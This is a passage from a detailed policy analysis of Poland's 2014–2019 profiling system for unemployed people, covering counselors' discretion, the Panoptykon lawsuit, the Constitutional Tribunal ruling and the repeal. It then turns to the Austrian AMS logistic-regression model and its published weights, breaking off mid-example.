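The ministry's handbook said counselors could change a profile if they sensed a "discrepancy between the attitude represented by the unemployed" and the person's answers. The rule would help a counselor who suspected somebody of lying to get into a particular profile. It fits the rest of the handbook, which warned that the unemployed might try to outsmart the system and advised counselors to hide the questionnaire from them.

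The warehouse worker's answers were true and the software had added them up correctly, so a counselor who followed the handbook closely would have found no discrepancy to report. But he needed a forklift course, which the law did not make available to people in profile III.

According to Flaszyńska, just over half of the offices in the ministry's 2016 survey complained that profiling was too inflexible and sometimes kept them from helping effectively, because each profile came with a closed list of programs. She is not very sympathetic, writing that staff said the profile made it impossible to help someone, although they had assigned the profile themselves and could change it whenever they reviewed the person's situation.

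She is formally right, and some of these employees may have been using the software as an excuse. But changing a profile because a person needed a particular program would have defeated the purpose of tying programs to profiles. The ministry had introduced the system to stop counselors from choosing freely whom to help. It then let them change profiles, which would have restored that choice if they had done it often. It also did little to explain when they should make changes, so their caution was sensible.

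Changing the profile would also have made little difference to about three-quarters of the people profiled in 2014. About 71 percent were in profile II and could already apply for every program. Another 5 percent were in profile I, where offices could make exceptions without changing the profile. The rest were in profile III, where counselors had their own reasons to hesitate before making a change.

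One reason was that offices received extra funds for getting more of their program participants into work, and could pay these out to staff as bonuses. Flaszyńska notes that the employees were poorly paid and often thought of the bonus as an extra month's salary. If a counselor moved someone from profile III to profile II and gave him a training place, the place went to a person with poor prospects instead of a candidate more likely to improve the office's results. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that he advised his staff to look for motivated people in profile I instead, because the office could be certain they would finish a course or internship.

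Pressure from job seekers might have led counselors to change more profiles, but there was very little of it. Job seekers could not appeal against a profile, did not see which answers the counselor had selected, and sometimes did not know that they had a profile. One man who had been through the interview had to ask the researcher what the three profiles were. A counselor who accepted the computed profile would therefore rarely have had to defend it to the job seeker. Niklas also writes in his HIIG summary that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

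### Four-minute interviews

The reform gave the offices a new task but no more staff. At first they had to profile everyone already on the register as well as new registrants. In one understaffed office, an interview took about seven minutes and 60 to 70 people came each day, which adds up to seven or eight hours of interviewing.

According to ministry statistics for December 2014, the average interview nationwide took 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions counselors had to ask. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took at most four minutes, or 15 seconds per question. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counselors did not ask some of the questions at all.

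After sixteen answers in four minutes, a counselor knows little about the person beyond what she has just entered. Many interviews also took place in open-plan or shared rooms, where people may not want to mention facts that might have justified a different profile, such as an illness or a criminal record. A counselor could therefore accept nearly every result without being biased toward the computer, because she had learned nothing that contradicted it.

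The large caseload helps explain the short interviews, but it is probably not the only cause. If counselors had hurried only because of the initial backlog, the interviews should have become longer in 2015, and there is no sign that they did. Flaszyńska writes that profiling became routine over time. She also thinks that many counselors saw it as a bureaucratic duty, which would have given them little reason to spend longer on it even when they could.

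Caseloads fell in later years. An OECD assessment found that the number of clients per employee dropped from 95 in 2014 to 48 in 2022. These figures are lower than the 234 per counselor because they count all employees, not only counselors. Several offices told Flaszyńska in 2020 that they had more time to talk to each person. This may help explain why counselors changed more profiles after the first months, although by then they also had more experience with the system.

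Caseloads and management also varied between counties. The 2022 article treats managers as intermediaries who passed the ministry's policy on to their staff. This would explain why counselors in so many offices made no changes at all. If a manager discouraged changes, or never mentioned them, a counselor who made one would have stood out among some twenty colleagues. But counselors may also have copied one another without instructions from above.

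### What counselors thought of profile III

Flaszyńska blames the training for some of the reluctance. She thinks it did too little to make clear that the questionnaire was meant to help counselors assess a person, not replace their judgment. She also says many counselors had never learned how to interview difficult clients. They read the questions out as written and did not know how to react when someone misunderstood one. Counselors trained this way would have found it hard to defend a different conclusion in writing.

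Counselors' opinions of the people in profile III also mattered. In two of the offices that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska studied, staff believed that most of them had registered only for the free health insurance and wanted neither help nor a job. One counselor called it "a big plus" that she did not have to look after them. At each short visit she asked whether anything had changed and, if not, made another appointment, which left her more time for the people she could help. She applied the same reasoning to people who did not want to work and those who were too ill to work.

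The belief was partly true. Many people did register mainly for the insurance, and some of them wanted to be in profile III, so a counselor who left that profile unchanged was doing what they wanted.

The mistake was to assume that everyone in profile III was uninterested in work. A counselor who assumed this would see nothing wrong when the software put someone there, and would then rarely meet that person. In one office, counselors met people in profile III as rarely as twice a year, compared with up to once a week for people in profile II. Someone who had given a careless answer in the first interview, or had become more hopeful since, had few opportunities to correct the counselor's impression.

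These meetings also made changing a profile more work for the counselor. Moving a person to profile II might take two minutes of typing, but it could increase their appointments from two a year to one a week. For a counselor responsible for 234 people, this was probably a stronger reason to accept the computed profile than having to justify a change. The evidence comes from interviews in a few offices, so nobody knows how many counselors thought this way.

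### Few changes as evidence of accuracy

The ministry defended the questionnaire by citing how few profiles counselors had changed. Thousands of trained employees met the job seekers in person and had the right to reject the computed profile, yet they accepted it in more than 99 cases out of 100. The argument is appealing at first because these decisions seem to provide more independent checks than any statistical test could.

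But the counselors gave their verdict after seeing the computed profile and had to explain it only if they rejected the profile, so their checks were not independent. The ministry knew this, since it had written the rules and the handbook that described the warning. Its statistics also showed that the average interview lasted about five minutes. Under these conditions, counselors would have changed very few profiles whether the questionnaire was flawless or poor.

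The ministry also, reasonably, cited the corrections when it moved the boundaries between the profiles in 2015. But if 13,000 changes were enough evidence to move the boundaries, the ministry could hardly treat their small number as proof that the profiles had been accurate.

Treating the low rate of changes as evidence that the questionnaire was accurate could have lowered the rate further. A counselor who heard that her colleagues accepted almost every profile had one more reason to doubt her own judgment when she disagreed. If she then accepted the result, the rate fell and the questionnaire looked even more accurate.

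The ministry could easily have run a better test. For a few weeks, it could have asked the counselors in its 24 pilot offices to write down the profile they would choose before they saw the computed one.

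## How Polish counselors influenced the profile through the answers they entered

Polish counselors rarely overrode a computed profile, but they had already influenced it through the sixteen answers they entered during the interview. They often had to decide what the job seeker's words meant before entering an answer.

### Open questions with closed answers

Some of the questions sounded open-ended, such as what made it difficult for the person to take up work and what they were able or ready to do to improve their chances. Job seekers replied in their own words, and the counselor then chose from a fixed list of answers that job seekers were not supposed to see.

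Survey researchers call this a precoded open question. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues explain, it works for facts such as age or schooling, where the designer can list every possible answer in advance. People's reasons for being out of work are much harder to list. The Polish questionnaire offered 22 or 23 obstacles (the published counts differ), including poor health, low pay, caring for children and "too much competition." It had no option for "other," probably because the software could not have scored it. The list also left out having no connections, looking unattractive, being homeless and having a criminal record, all of which people had mentioned during the ministry's 2013 trial.

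The question about improving one's chances had 13 options, among them shift work, part-time work and going abroad. Someone might say they would go abroad if the pay was high enough, and the counselor had to decide quickly whether that counted as a yes. People also could not agree to options they had never heard. One experienced counselor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that this question needed a lot of explaining and that she had to "steer" the conversation. She meant clarifying the question, but any examples she gave would also have affected the answers. A counselor may record a man who shrugs at the general question as unwilling to do anything, but if she asks whether he would work shifts, he may say yes, and the software will count that in his favor.

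Small choices like this could decide the profile. The warehouse worker had 60 points, just enough for profile III. Eight came from being unable to say when he could start, and seven from seeing no chance of work unless the office found him a job. Suppose he had actually said that he could start any time if he got a ride, and that nobody would take him at his age without the office's help. A sympathetic counselor could honestly record that he can start immediately and that he has a chance with the office's support. Both answers score zero, which would leave him with 45 points, well inside profile II.

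### Homelessness on a list that left it out

If a man said that nobody would hire him because he was homeless, the counselor had no matching answer to select. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counselors dealt with this in three ways.

One counselor picked the listed answer closest to the person's problem. If she thought employers were put off only by the lack of an address, she ticked "too much competition." If the person was dirty and smelled, she ticked a lack of job-search skills and self-presentation. A counselor in another office kept asking questions until she found a problem that was on the list, such as poor health or not being convinced of the need to work. The third approach was to make sure a homeless person was placed in profile III whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska do not say whether staff did this by overriding the profile or by choosing answers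 that added up to enough points.

These approaches produced different records of the same problem. "Too much competition" attributed it to the labor market rather than to a failing of the job seeker, as poor self-presentation did. Asking about other problems at least gave the counselor a chance to record something true, but the record of a homeless man with a bad knee would mention only his knee. If she instead recorded that he wasn't convinced he needed to work, she would be treating his lack of housing as a fault in his attitude.

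Sending every homeless person to profile III took the actual problem into account, which the questionnaire did not, but it treated all homeless people as if they needed the same thing. Profile III may have suited those who mainly needed the health insurance, but not those who wanted a job. The researchers heard of this approach in the same office where a counselor picked the nearest option, so the outcome could depend on who in that office did the interview.

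### How common this was

The 2019 survey shows that such decisions were routine. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked how often counselors departed from the script or met an answer that did not fit.

| In at least half of interviews, the counselor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| helped the job seeker understand the questions | 98% |
| reworded questions | 82% |
| changed the order of the questions | 62% |
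| met an answer that was not on the list | 61% |

Counselors used their judgment far more often when entering answers than when changing the resulting profile. If the respondents all did about the same number of interviews, the last row implies that at least three interviews in ten produced an answer with no matching option. Counselors overrode fewer than four profiles in a hundred, at least in the years up to 2016. The two figures come from different years, and the survey relies on counselors' own estimates, but the gap is too large for either problem to matter much.

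Most of the counselors had good reason to depart from the script. Two-thirds said that job seekers had trouble with some of the questions, and one question asked people to predict whether they would soon find work on their own, which many could not have known. Even when a counselor reads a question exactly as written, the answers are not comparable if many job seekers misunderstand it.

The offices had no common instructions on how to reword the questions or what to do with an answer that did not fit, so each counselor worked out her own method. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues conclude that the answers only looked standardized. They may have been useful to a counselor working with a particular person, but it made little sense to add them up and compare the totals. The system's main purpose was to treat people in different counties alike, so this is a serious criticism.

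Counselors could also fill in an answer without asking the question. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska think this was most likely when the counselor believed she already knew the answer. She might see in the file that a man had turned down several jobs and conclude that he did not want to work, although he could have had other reasons and his situation might have changed since. The software had already taken those refusals from the office's records and given him points for them, so they would count against him twice if the counselor also marked him as unmotivated because of them.

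Job seekers were not always frank either, because the counselor questioning them could later penalize them for not cooperating. The report on the 2013 trial noted signs that people were saying what they thought the office wanted to hear. A counselor who accepted every answer would therefore have made mistakes too.

### Interpreting an answer or aiming for a profile

The warehouse worker's counselor might tick the two favorable answers because she thinks they are what he meant, or because she wants him to get the forklift course. Interpreting what he said was part of her job, and the questionnaire could not have worked without it. But if she ticks them to get him the course, she has chosen the profile first and is filling in the questionnaire to match. The two cases differ in whether she would have ticked the same answers if they had led to another profile. Nobody could tell which had happened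 from the saved answers, because they would be identical.

Counselors in different offices described interpreting answers, and the survey suggests that most of them did it all the time. There is less evidence that they aimed for particular profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in their 2022 article that some counselors worked around the system "without overtly correcting it," and they treat this as one of the ways in which individual counselors differed. Such a workaround could involve choosing convenient answers, but it could also take other forms, such as profiling the person again after their situation changed. Some staff did decide on the profile first, because they sent homeless people to profile III whatever their score. It is unknown how many counselors did this, or how often.

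Influencing the profile this way would not have been difficult. After a few hundred interviews, a counselor could probably tell which answers tended to lead to profile III, even if she had never seen the points. Choosing a different answer was also much less trouble than an override, and she did not have to give a reason for it. The ministry knew that counselors were avoiding overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues mention that it took steps to encourage overrides, including a list of ready-made reasons that counselors could choose from.

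A counselor could not change a person's age, schooling or time out of work, and would have had to enter several false answers to move someone with 90 points into profile II. But near the boundaries between profiles, where the score was least informative, interpreting one or two answers generously was enough to change the profile.

A counselor's opinion of the job seeker could also do harm. If she believed that a woman had come only for the insurance, she could read each doubtful answer as a sign that the woman did not want to work, and the total would then seem to confirm her suspicion.

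### Favoring people who were easy to place

Because money was short, staff had to choose again among the people whose profile let them apply for a program. They did not use the questionnaire for this second choice.

Bonuses for good employment results gave staff a reason to choose people who would probably find work anyway, a practice known as creaming. According to an evaluation that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite, staff gave the programs to the more promising candidates.

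Suppose an office has one training place left and two applicants. The course would raise the first applicant's chance of finding work from 70 to 75 percent and the second's from 20 to 40 percent. The second would gain four times as much, but the first would be almost twice as likely to have a job afterwards. If the office's results depend on how many participants have jobs after the course, a counselor who follows the figures will choose the first applicant, who needs the course less.

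The manager who advised his staff to look for motivated people in profile I openly described this as having to "pick raisins." He said he would not make someone with one leg shorter than the other run a race. He said everyone gained because some 6,000 people were happy, the staff got their bonuses and the minister got good figures. Choosing people who are certain to attend does avoid wasting places on those who drop out, but the people chosen may also be certain to find a job without the office. His account also omits the people who got nothing.

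Profile I was so small that most of the favoritism probably occurred in profile II, where staff needed no exception. Critics had complained of the same favoritism before the reform. The ministry restricted who could apply for programs, but it still let the same offices choose among those people and rewarded the offices for choosing the strongest.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska link the bonuses to who got into programs, not to which answers counselors ticked. Counselors had little need to adjust the answers for the sake of bonuses, since they could favor promising clients after profiling.

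### Judgment that left no trace

The system kept a record of overrides and the counselor's reasons for them. But when a counselor interpreted a job seeker's answer, the system recorded only the option she ticked, as if the job seeker had chosen it.

The ministry analyzed the reasons for overrides and, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found, considered reprogramming the formula to predict when counselors would make a change, although it does not seem to have done so. It could not learn anything comparable from the ticked answers, because a homeless man recorded under "too much competition" looked the same in the data as anyone who complained about competition. The ministry also used data from the first five months of profiling to redraw the boundaries between the profiles, so counselors' improvised answers helped set the new boundaries for everyone else.

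Job seekers could not see which options the counselor had ticked, so they could not tell her that she had misunderstood them. Even with a right of appeal, it would have been hard to prove that an answer was wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out that officials ordinarily exercise discretion by applying a legal rule to a particular case, so someone else can compare the decision with the rule. No Polish rule determined whether homelessness counted as competition, poor health or a lack of motivation. Under the old system, a woman over 50 could prove that she belonged to a priority group by showing her identity card, but under profiling her group depended partly on how a counselor interpreted her answers.

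This hidden judgment could help a job seeker when a counselor's generous reading of an answer made up for a badly weighted question. But counselors introduced new errors when they were in a hurry, guessed, or disliked the job seeker. To find out how much the result depended on the counselor, two counselors would have to record the same interview separately, and someone would still have to judge which of them had understood the job seeker better.

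Quiet corrections also hurt other job seekers, because they hid the formula's mistakes from the ministry. If the warehouse worker's counselor ticked two more favorable answers, he could apply for his forklift course, but the questionnaire would appear to have worked. If she instead overrode the profile and wrote that he needed a license for a job that was waiting for him, the ministry would have a record of the mistake. A few thousand such notes might have persuaded the ministry to change the rule for the next person.

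## The Polish court rulings and the end of profiling

### The lawsuit over the points

People outside the labor offices could do little to get a bad rule changed, because the labor ministry kept the rules secret. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the ministry portrayed the unemployed as fraudsters who would manipulate their results if they knew the formula.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog organization, already had the list of questions and a leaked copy of the ministry's handbook, but neither showed how many points went with each answer. In July 2015 the foundation sent the ministry a table of the questions and answers and asked it to fill in the points. It also asked for the boundaries between the profiles, and who had adapted the software and when. The ministry answered only the questions about the software. It refused to disclose the points and the boundaries because,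 in its view, they were not public information.

The foundation went to court that September. Under Polish law, the way public bodies handle people's cases is public information. The foundation argued that this included the points, since they determined what help a person could get. In some counties they could determine whether a person got any help at all. Of 104 randomly chosen offices, 40 had started neither of the two optional programs for people in profile III.

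The foundation won on April 5, 2016. In *II SAB/Wa 1012/15* (2016), the Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie, Warsaw's administrative court, gave the minister 14 days from receiving the final judgment to deal with the requests the ministry had refused. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur read the ruling as confirming that a formula affecting the distribution of public services is public information. The scoring rules came out after the judgment, according to the HIIG summary.

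The ministry's fear had some basis, since some people did choose their answers to get into profile III. But they could not easily change the answers that came from the office's records. Secrecy also harmed honest people, because a man placed in profile III by a single point had no way of knowing which answer had put him there.

### What the Ombudsman asked for

Whether the ministry had been entitled to write the formula remained an open question after its publication. In January 2014, two months before parliament passed the reform, Fundacja Panoptykon (2014) had argued that the key rules on profiling belonged in a statute and that a ministerial regulation could only fill in the details. The foundation later also called for a right to appeal against a profile.

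Adam Bodnar, Poland's Ombudsman, took both complaints to the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016. In his application, *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich* (2016), he approved of profiling as a way to divide help among the unemployed and wrote that the state urgently needed to manage that help better. His office had already written to the minister in December 2014 and March 2015. In one letter, *Do MPiPS ws. ochrony danych osobowych podczas profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnych*, the Ombudsman welcomed the minister's plan for full rules on the data but said that they should have come before profiling began.

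Five judges of the Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously on June 6, 2018 (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). The table lists the three rules the Ombudsman challenged and the other parties' positions.

| Rule and objection | Labor minister | Lower house of parliament | Prosecutor General | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute: offices must assign a profile, but there is no appeal against it | constitutional | constitutional | constitutional | constitutional |
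| Statute: the minister decides by regulation how offices assign profiles | constitutional | unconstitutional | unconstitutional | unconstitutional |
| Regulation: the list of fifteen factors | constitutional | no position | no separate ruling needed | no separate ruling needed |

Only the minister defended the second rule. Even the lower house, which had passed the rule three years earlier, told the Tribunal that it gave the minister too much freedom. The Tribunal did not need to rule separately on the list of factors, because a regulation loses its force when the provision authorizing it is unconstitutional.

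### Why a profile needed no appeal of its own

The Polish constitution lets people bring their "case" before a court and appeal first-instance decisions. The Ombudsman argued that a profile could exclude a job seeker from a program that the local office was offering, and that a step with such serious consequences required an effective means of appeal. The other parties replied that assigning a profile was a technical act.

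The Tribunal only partly agreed with them. It considered collecting the data technical, but found that turning the data into points and then into a profile meant evaluating a person, which was the part that mattered for the unemployed. The judges nevertheless concluded that a profile did not settle anyone's rights. It ruled out some programs without entitling anyone to the others, so it was a step toward a later decision about a particular kind of help. They added that the constitution obliges the state to fight unemployment but does not entitle an individual to any particular program. Even if a profile counted as a decision, it would be a preliminary one that a court could examine when reviewing the final decision. Parliament was therefore free to put speed and cost ahead of a right to contest every step.

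This reasoning depends on whether the later review works. The Tribunal had two published rulings to consider, both from the administrative court in Poznań.

In the first case, from October 2015, a man had lost his unemployed status after refusing to draw up an action plan. He said the counselor had fitted his words to the options in the software and that the answers were "not mine but the employee's." The court had a printout of his questionnaire and a recording of the interview. It rejected his complaint, finding that he had persistently refused to answer questions.

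The second case, from September 2016, had the opposite outcome. An office had refused a woman a grant for further study because it had put her in profile III four months earlier, and that profile did not include such grants. The Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Poznaniu set aside the refusal and the decision upholding it. It held that profiling must not be automated or rest on a single standardized survey, and that officials could not apply the software mechanically. They had to assess her needs and abilities as a whole, profile her again and then reconsider the grant.

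The minister had argued that nobody could review a profile because offices did not record the interviews. The Tribunal rightly cited these cases in reply, since the Poznań court had reviewed two profiles. But two published rulings are weak evidence that the safeguard worked, because the offices had profiled more than two million people in 2014 alone. The Tribunal also called the available remedies flawed.

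One flaw is that a review can begin only after the office has issued a formal decision. Suppose the warehouse worker asks about the forklift course and his counselor tells him that it is closed to people in profile III. If he believes her and doesn't apply, he has no refusal to appeal. If he applies anyway, he must wait for the refusal, appeal to the provincial governor and then perhaps go to court, by which time the firm will probably have hired someone else. The Ombudsman had complained that such reviews had no deadline. The Tribunal replied that the courts had a general duty to act promptly and that setting deadlines was a matter for parliament.

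A quicker remedy was to ask the office for a new profile. The minister said that job seekers could do this at any time, but the Tribunal found no rule that clearly gave them this right. The regulation set out when offices could or had to profile someone again, but not whether a job seeker could request it. The judges called such requests the simplest and cheapest way to correct mistakes and thought that the law should provide for them. I find this hard to reconcile with their ruling on appeals, because job seekers had more need of an appeal if the best remedy had no clear legal basis.

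### Why the minister could not decide which data to collect

On the second point, the Tribunal applied a strict constitutional rule that only a statute can oblige people to disclose information about themselves. The statute must also set out the principles and procedure for collecting that information. A minister may settle technical details by regulation, but the statute has to provide guidelines for the regulation's content. The rule is meant to ensure that parliament decides openly how far the state may intrude into people's lives. It mattered here because anyone who refused to be profiled lost their unemployed status.

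The employment statute fell far short of this standard. It named the people involved in profiling, required offices to profile people soon after registration, and listed the help available in each profile. Parliament left the minister to decide which data offices should collect, how the data became points, whether a counselor could set a different profile by hand, and how a job seeker could see or correct the data.

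The statute's only guideline was that the minister should bear in mind "increasing the chances of the unemployed person on the labor market." The Tribunal thought this merely restated the purpose of the whole statute. The guideline did not specify whether the minister should use a questionnaire, a skills test or a medical examination. It also did not specify whether offices could ask about sex, age and disability, as they did, or about looks, race and religion, which also matter to many employers.

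The minister argued that offices needed the data to help people. The Tribunal replied that the constitution lists the reasons for which the state may limit rights, and administrative efficiency is not among them. The minister also argued that offices had collected such data for decades. This was true of age, schooling and work history, but most of the questions about a person's readiness to work were new. In any case, the judges held that a long-standing practice can still be unconstitutional.

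The Tribunal also doubted that members of parliament knew what they were authorizing. The government had attached a draft of the regulation to the bill in November 2013, but by the end of December the ministry was consulting on a very different version. The judges found no sign that members had received the new text before they voted.

The judges then turned to the questionnaire, which the Ombudsman had not challenged. They found that it modified the regulation's factors by developing or specifying them. For example, the regulation listed "skills," but the questionnaire asked about foreign languages, which weighed heavily in the score even though neither the statute nor the regulation on profiling mentioned them. To assess reasons for taking up work, another factor in the regulation, it asked whether the person would choose a minimum-wage job or no job. It also counted work experience only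 from the past five years, a limit that the regulation did not contain.

This finding shows how far the actual rules had moved from the published ones, though the Tribunal did not base its ruling on it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur argue that the gap between the law and the formula would have remained even if parliament had copied the regulation's list into the statute. They are right about the formula, but I doubt that copying the list would have satisfied the Tribunal, which also criticized the statute for not covering scoring or manual changes. A lawful statute would have had to include at least an outline of both.

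### What the Tribunal said about counselors

Counselors changed few profiles, but this played no part in the Tribunal's decision to strike the system down. The judges did not find that the software was in effect making the decisions.

They did note that the counselor had to interpret job seekers' answers, that the computed score did not bind her, and that she had to give detailed reasons for choosing another profile. The Tribunal wrote that there was no complete and current information on how often counselors did so. It relied on a 2015 Panoptykon survey of 35 offices and did not cite the national rate that the ministry had sent to offices that year. Counselors in some of the surveyed offices changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while in others they almost never did, or did so only when the job seeker asked in writing. Offices with similar numbers of unemployed people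 also differed widely.

In the judgment, counselors' power to change a profile matters mainly because the statute did not include it. They had this power only under the handbook, an unpublished ministry document that was not a source of law. The ministry could have removed the power by issuing a new edition, without asking parliament or telling the public.

On the same day, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018) listed further gaps in the law for parliament and the minister. Several concerned personal data. For instance, job seekers never expressly consented to the use of information about disabilities, and no rule limited how long offices could keep the results. The judges objected to rules that treated people as objects and then punished them severely for refusing to cooperate.

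The law also did not settle whether the software's result was binding or a counselor could correct it, and the Tribunal wrote that a statute had to settle this. If the software decided alone, Polish data-protection law and Article 22 of the GDPR would require extra safeguards for job seekers. For most such decisions, these include the right to have a human intervene, to state one's view and to contest the result. Poland's data-protection inspector had warned the Tribunal in January 2018 that the law did not rule out purely automated profiles and contained no such safeguards.

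The judges considered what the rules allowed rather than what counselors did. By their reasoning, parliament could apparently have closed this gap by adding one sentence that gave counselors the final decision, even if counselors kept accepting more than 96 percent of profiles. In the case of the woman who wanted to study, the Poznań court had required more than the power to depart from the computed profile. It relied on officials' ordinary duty to establish all the facts of a case, so an official also had to look at the person's situation and check that the profile still fitted it.

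### How profiling ended

The Tribunal kept the unconstitutional provision in force for twelve months after the judgment's publication on June 14, 2018, to avoid interrupting help for the unemployed. Offices could keep using the system during that time, and individual decisions they had already made remained valid. The judges expected parliament to use the year to give profiling a proper legal basis.

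Parliament abolished profiling instead, with an act of April 26, 2019. The explanatory memorandum submitted to the Sejm, the lower house, gave the judgment as the reason for the change. But the judgment required only that parliament either improve the rules or end profiling, so it does not explain why parliament chose to end it.

Profiling probably ended partly because few people still wanted to save it. Both the labor offices and the Supreme Audit Office had criticized the system, and in January 2017, almost a year and a half before the judgment, a newspaper announced the end of compulsory profiling. To save the system, the government would have had to ask parliament to vote on the data, the outlines of the scoring and the counselor's powers. The ministry had avoided that debate in 2014, and by 2019 it had less reason to expect to win.

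Since the repeal, offices have based their help on individual action plans, which already existed alongside the profiles. *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych* (Kuba and Staszewska, 2022) states that the plan must suit the person's needs and abilities and take account of their education, experience and prospects of taking a job or starting a business. The warehouse worker no longer needs a different profile to apply for the forklift course, but the office must still have money for it.

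The repeal also gave counselors back much of the discretion that the 2014 reform had tried to restrict. Counselors no longer risk deferring to a bad score, but the repeal did not resolve the old complaint that nobody could see how offices chose whom to help. Offices can still sort people informally, as two did in 2020 when they marked job seekers with letters, and a private letter code is even harder to challenge than a published formula.

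### A lost opportunity or a violation of rights

Flaszyńska asks in the full title of her 2020 article whether profiling was a failed experiment or a lost opportunity. Much of her evidence supports the second view, since two of the main faults, the closed lists of programs and the counselors' poor training, could have been fixed. The ministry could have let people in every profile apply for every program, treated the profile as advice, and taught counselors how to interview people and when to disagree with the software. Offices would then have kept a common set of questions without excluding anyone from programs.

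Kuba and Staszewska argue that the same system violated unemployed people's right to equal treatment, because the profile could bar a person from most programs. International and Polish rules allow special measures for people who have particular trouble finding work. Kuba and Staszewska read these rules as permitting extra help for such groups, but not taking help away from other people. They also treat help in finding work as part of the right to work, which Poland has recognized in international treaties, and warn that a lack of help can prolong unemployment.

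The distinction between extra help and lost help is less clear when the budget is fixed, because if single parents get more training places, other people get fewer. But lower priority is still different from exclusion. Under the old priority rules, an office could offer an unfilled training place to anyone, whereas under profiling it could not offer the place to someone in profile III without first changing their profile, even if nobody else wanted it.

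The appeal to a right to work is harder to assess. The Tribunal held that the constitution gives nobody a claim to a particular program, and the treaties that Kuba and Staszewska cite oblige states to work toward full employment, which also falls short of a right to a specific training course. Equal treatment is the better argument. Under it, the state can limit who gets training but needs a good reason for excluding people, and a one-point difference on an untested scale is not a good reason.

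The two views overlap. Kuba and Staszewska accept that some groups need specially targeted help, and their main objection would not apply to a system that only advised counselors. They would still want job seekers to know how the system worked and to be able to challenge its results, which an account of profiling as a lost opportunity can easily leave out. Even with less restrictive closed lists and better-trained counselors, the warehouse worker would not have known which of his answers had counted against him.

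Kuba and Staszewska also note that parliament repealed profiling on formal grounds, so a later government could bring it back. A new statute could list the data, outline the scoring and give counselors the final decision. That would meet the Tribunal's main objections but still bar about a third of the unemployed from the regular programs. Kuba and Staszewska expect interest in profiling to grow, including in systems that use machine learning, and they cite research in which such models were more likely to misclassify migrants, disabled people and older people as high-risk. They want any new Polish law to give job seekers adequate ways to protect themselves.

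## How the Austrian model estimated a job seeker's chances

The AMS took its weights from the records of earlier job seekers, whereas Polish officials had settled their points by discussion. It commissioned a Vienna research company, Synthesis Forschung, to build the model, and *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) explains how it worked.

### Two forecasts and three groups

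The model made two forecasts for each person. The short-term forecast was the probability of working at least 90 days in the next seven months, and the long-term forecast was the probability of working at least 180 days in the next two years. Only unsubsidized jobs counted, including part-time ones.

The model placed people in the high group if their short-term probability was above 66 percent and in the low group if their long-term probability was below 25 percent. Everyone else was in the medium group, including many people with poor prospects. *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of training slides for AMS staff, gives the real case of a 42-year-old electrical engineer in Salzburg who had been unemployed for nine months. He was in the medium group because his short-term probability was 25 percent and his long-term probability was 36 percent.

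Three rules took precedence over the forecasts. Anyone with a firm job offer went into the high group, and everyone under 18 went into the medium group. People aged 18 to 24 could not be in the low group, because Austria guarantees training to young people up to 25.

### The published equation

The forecasts can be written as a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It gives each characteristic the weight that best fits the outcomes of past cases, then adds up the weights that apply to a new person. The sum *s* can be any number, so a formula turns it into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

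*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

The constant *e* is about 2.718. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a higher sum gives a higher probability.

Holl and colleagues published one equation as an example. It gives the short-term probability at the start of unemployment for people with complete records. The sum begins at 0.10, and each characteristic then changes it as follows:

| Characteristic | Change to the sum |
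|---|---|
| Sex | man 0; woman −0.14 |
| Age | under 30 0; 30 to 49 −0.13; 50 or over −0.70 |
| Citizenship | Austria 0; other EU country +0.16; non-EU country −0.05 |
| Education | compulsory schooling at most 0; apprenticeship or vocational school +0.28; upper secondary or university +0.01 |
| Care duties | no 0; yes −0.15 |
| Health limitation | no 0; yes −0.67 |
| Previous occupation | services 0; production +0.17 |
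| Regional labor market | type 1 0; type 2 −0.34; type 3 −0.18; type 4 −0.83; type 5 −0.82 |
| Time in work, past four years | at least 75% 0; less −0.74 |
| Years with a new or continuing period of unemployment, past four years | none 0; one +0.65; two +1.19; three or four +1.98 |
| Unemployed for 180 days or more at a stretch, past four years | no 0; yes −0.80 |
| Most intensive AMS program, past four years | none 0; support −0.57; training −0.21; subsidized job −0.43 |

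The categories with zero weight describe a young Austrian man with little schooling but a history of steady service work, living in a region with a good labor market. His sum is 0.10, which gives a probability of 52 percent. With an apprenticeship, his sum would be 0.38 and his probability 59 percent. Critics asked why the model compared everyone with young Austrian men. In the AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to the Austrian ombud for equal treatment, board chairman Herbert Buchinger replied that the choice of comparison group doesn't affect the results. That is correct. If older women were the comparison group, the weights for youth and for being a man would be positive, and every probability would stay the same.

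Some of the weights make little sense as causes. Being unemployed in three or four of the past four years adds 1.98 to the sum, more than any other characteristic, and would raise the young man's probability to 89 percent. Many people with that record were probably seasonal workers who lost and regained a job every year. Training lowers the sum, most likely because the AMS had sent people to courses when they were already struggling. Marte-Huainigg told staff that the model showed correlations, not causes.

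Because the model used administrative records, it lacked much of what a counselor might learn in a conversation. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) listed motivation, addiction, debt and housing among the factors the model left out.

### One child, two groups

Suppose a 35-year-old Austrian woman has finished an apprenticeship and lives in a region of type 1. She worked in a shop for most of the past four years and was unemployed once, for two months, without attending a program. Her sum is

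0.10 − 0.14 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.76

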